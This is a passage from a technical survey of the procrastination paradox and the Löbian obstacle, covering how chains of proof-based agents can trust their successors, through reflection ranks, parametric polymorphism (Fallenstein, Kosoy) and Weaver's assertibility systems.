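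This is enough trust for a version of the button problem. If the agents search for a proof for only a limited time, E_n is a Σ1 statement, so each agent can trust its successor about it. By the usual four-line argument, every T_n proves E_n. But these theories are sound, so every E_n is also true, and infinitely many agents press the button.

The agents press because they run out of time before they find their proofs. Before agent n can use its trust axiom, it must confirm every Σ1 statement that the stronger theory proves with a proof coded by a number up to n, and these searches can become extremely long as n grows. The argument works for any computable time limit, so a longer limit doesn't bring the paradox back. When an agent in this chain waits, it is correct that a later one will press.

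If the agents never stop searching, E_n becomes a Σ2 statement. The third row of the table then implies that no sound series that a computer can list provides the trust they would need.

### Ranks and natural theories

Among sound extensions of ACA_0, every chain of trust about Π¹₁ statements ("all sets of numbers have this arithmetical property") must end, whether or not a computer can list it. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* uses this fact to assign an ordinal, called a reflection rank, to each theory whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. A theory's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the theories it proves sound in this sense. For theories above a certain strength, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal.

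To trust its successor this much, an agent has to choose one with a lower rank. Ranks can't decrease forever, so the chain must end. Fallenstein's agents can continue forever because they can know that a theory is consistent without having a higher rank than the theory.

Fallenstein's series also seems to go against a pattern in mathematics. Natural theories, those that mathematicians use for their own sake, appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength, with no endless descent among them. Known examples of endless descent rely on artificial devices such as ψ(n). Łełyk and Walsh doubt that one can avoid such devices, but nobody can prove in general that they are unavoidable, because "natural theory" has no mathematical definition.

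Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, show that consistency strength well-orders one large family of theories, apart from ties. The family therefore contains no endless chain of theories that each prove the next consistent. It starts with ACA_0 and contains the theories we can build by repeatedly adding certain statements about the soundness of theories already in it. Together these theories amount to bar induction, a much stronger theory that permits induction along any well-ordering.

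They also give two conditions that are enough for this result in any family of Π¹₁-sound theories. First, whenever two theories in the family have the same Π¹₁ theorems, the base theory must prove that they do. Second, each theory's Π¹₁ theorems must follow from the base theory plus the Π¹₁ soundness of the theories ranked below it.

Fallenstein's series, rebuilt on ACA_0, fails the second condition. None of its theories proves that another is right about Π¹₁ statements, so under the condition they could prove only the Π¹₁ theorems of ACA_0. But each also proves that the next is consistent. The series can descend forever because its theories differ in a way that is not reflected in their ranks.

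### Trust up to an unspecified bound

Fallenstein also devised parametric polymorphism, a way for all the agents to use the same theory. We start with a theory that is true of the ordinary numbers, such as PA, and add a symbol κ for a number whose value the theory doesn't specify. The new theory, T_κ, also contains a restricted trust schema for itself:

- If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

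This doesn't let T_κ prove its own consistency, because the theory can't prove that κ > 0. If κ is 0, the schema holds trivially. Suppose all the axioms hold when κ is n. Then every theorem φ also holds when κ is n, which is what the schema requires when κ is n + 1. By induction, the theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ.

Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that the world will survive for κ steps from now. If κ > 0, the agent can infer from its successor's proof that the world will survive for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over, which makes κ steps when added to the agent's own. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory. Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, the world survives for any number of steps.

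Now let the goal be that someone presses the button at most κ steps from now. If κ is 0, this means pressing it immediately. No agent can rule out that κ is 0, so none can prove that waiting is safe, and the first agent presses. Adding the axiom "κ is at least 5" would let the agent wait, but only for a successor with the weaker axiom "κ is at least 4", so the result is again a finite ladder.

Vanessa Kosoy tried to remove κ from the goal, so that agents could pursue goals about the whole future. In Kosoy's version, an agent can ask a black box whether κ is greater than some number. The real box always answers yes, but the agents' theory implies that it will answer no once the number is large enough. This brings back the procrastination paradox, because each agent expects a later one to get the answer no and press the button, which never happens. Kosoy's solution was to allow only goals for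 which any failure becomes certain after some finite time, such as "output m² at step m, for every m".

Kosoy's agents take κ to be a finite number, so they believe that their chain will in effect end. In 2014, Kosoy proposed letting κ stand for an ordinal instead, so that an agent could prove that the chain is infinite by showing that κ is at least ω. But the trust schema needs an ordinal immediately before κ, and limit ordinals such as ω have none. Kosoy added a note saying that the formalism was wrong.

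Ordinals can still be useful for goals with a flexible deadline, and Fallenstein worked on a version for these. An agent could then aim to do something eventually without choosing the deadline yet. Since ordinals can't descend forever, some agent has to choose a finite deadline, and a later agent has to meet it.

A theory can also trust itself if it doesn't specify its own code. *Self-referential theories* (2020) explains that, given certain assumptions, a true theory can't state both that it is true and which program lists its theorems. It can state that it is true and that some such program exists, as William Reinhardt conjectured and Timothy Carlson proved. Or it can state its exact code, but not that it is true. The paper extends these results to families of theories that refer to each other. An agent that builds or rewrites its successor will usually know the successor's code, so the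 first option doesn't suit it well.

### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) lets all the agents use the same system but changes what they infer from a proof. If an agent's successor has proved φ, the agent concludes that φ is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. The system always allows the step from φ to "φ is assertible", but doesn't always allow the step back. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

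These restrictions prevent the liar sentence from producing a contradiction. Let L be "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves "not L". To get a contradiction, we would also need to prove that L is not assertible, which would require the inference from "L is assertible" to L. Assuming that L either is or isn't assertible would be less harmful than allowing that inference, but the system could then prove that a contradiction is assertible.

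Weaver adds the assertibility predicate to a theory that extends PA. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system doesn't prove that it is consistent. If the original theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement. It also never proves that such a statement is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on to any finite depth.

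Weaver then adds the rule that if φ would permit an agent to do something, "φ is assertible" permits it too. An assistant that uses the same system can report that it has proved φ, and the agent can act on that report without checking the proof.

Letting a successor act independently is harder, because each handover adds another "it is assertible that". Weaver deals with this by giving each agent i a depth κ_i, where κ_i = κ_(i+1) + 1. Agent i may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth κ_i. Its successor's proof gives depth κ_(i+1), and the handover adds one more level, which makes κ_i. But κ_1 would have to be larger than every ordinary number, because the depths decrease by 1 forever without running out. Weaver calls this reasoning nonstandard and thinks the problem, as usually posed, is unlikely to have a standard solution.

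Proving that a goal is assertible to depth κ_1 doesn't guarantee that anyone achieves it. Weaver's derivation requires only that each successor take a permitted action, and handing over to the next agent is such an action. If the goal is to press the button, every agent could make a permitted handover without anyone ever pressing it. The theorem about false statements doesn't rule this out, because it covers only finite depths.

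*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) has since added a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema and applies to the system's own sentences. Because sentences about their own truth don't always have a clear meaning, another predicate marks which sentences are meaningful. Weaver proves that the combined system is consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee that any agent in the chain will press the button, since Visser's theories are also consistent and agents that use them never press it.
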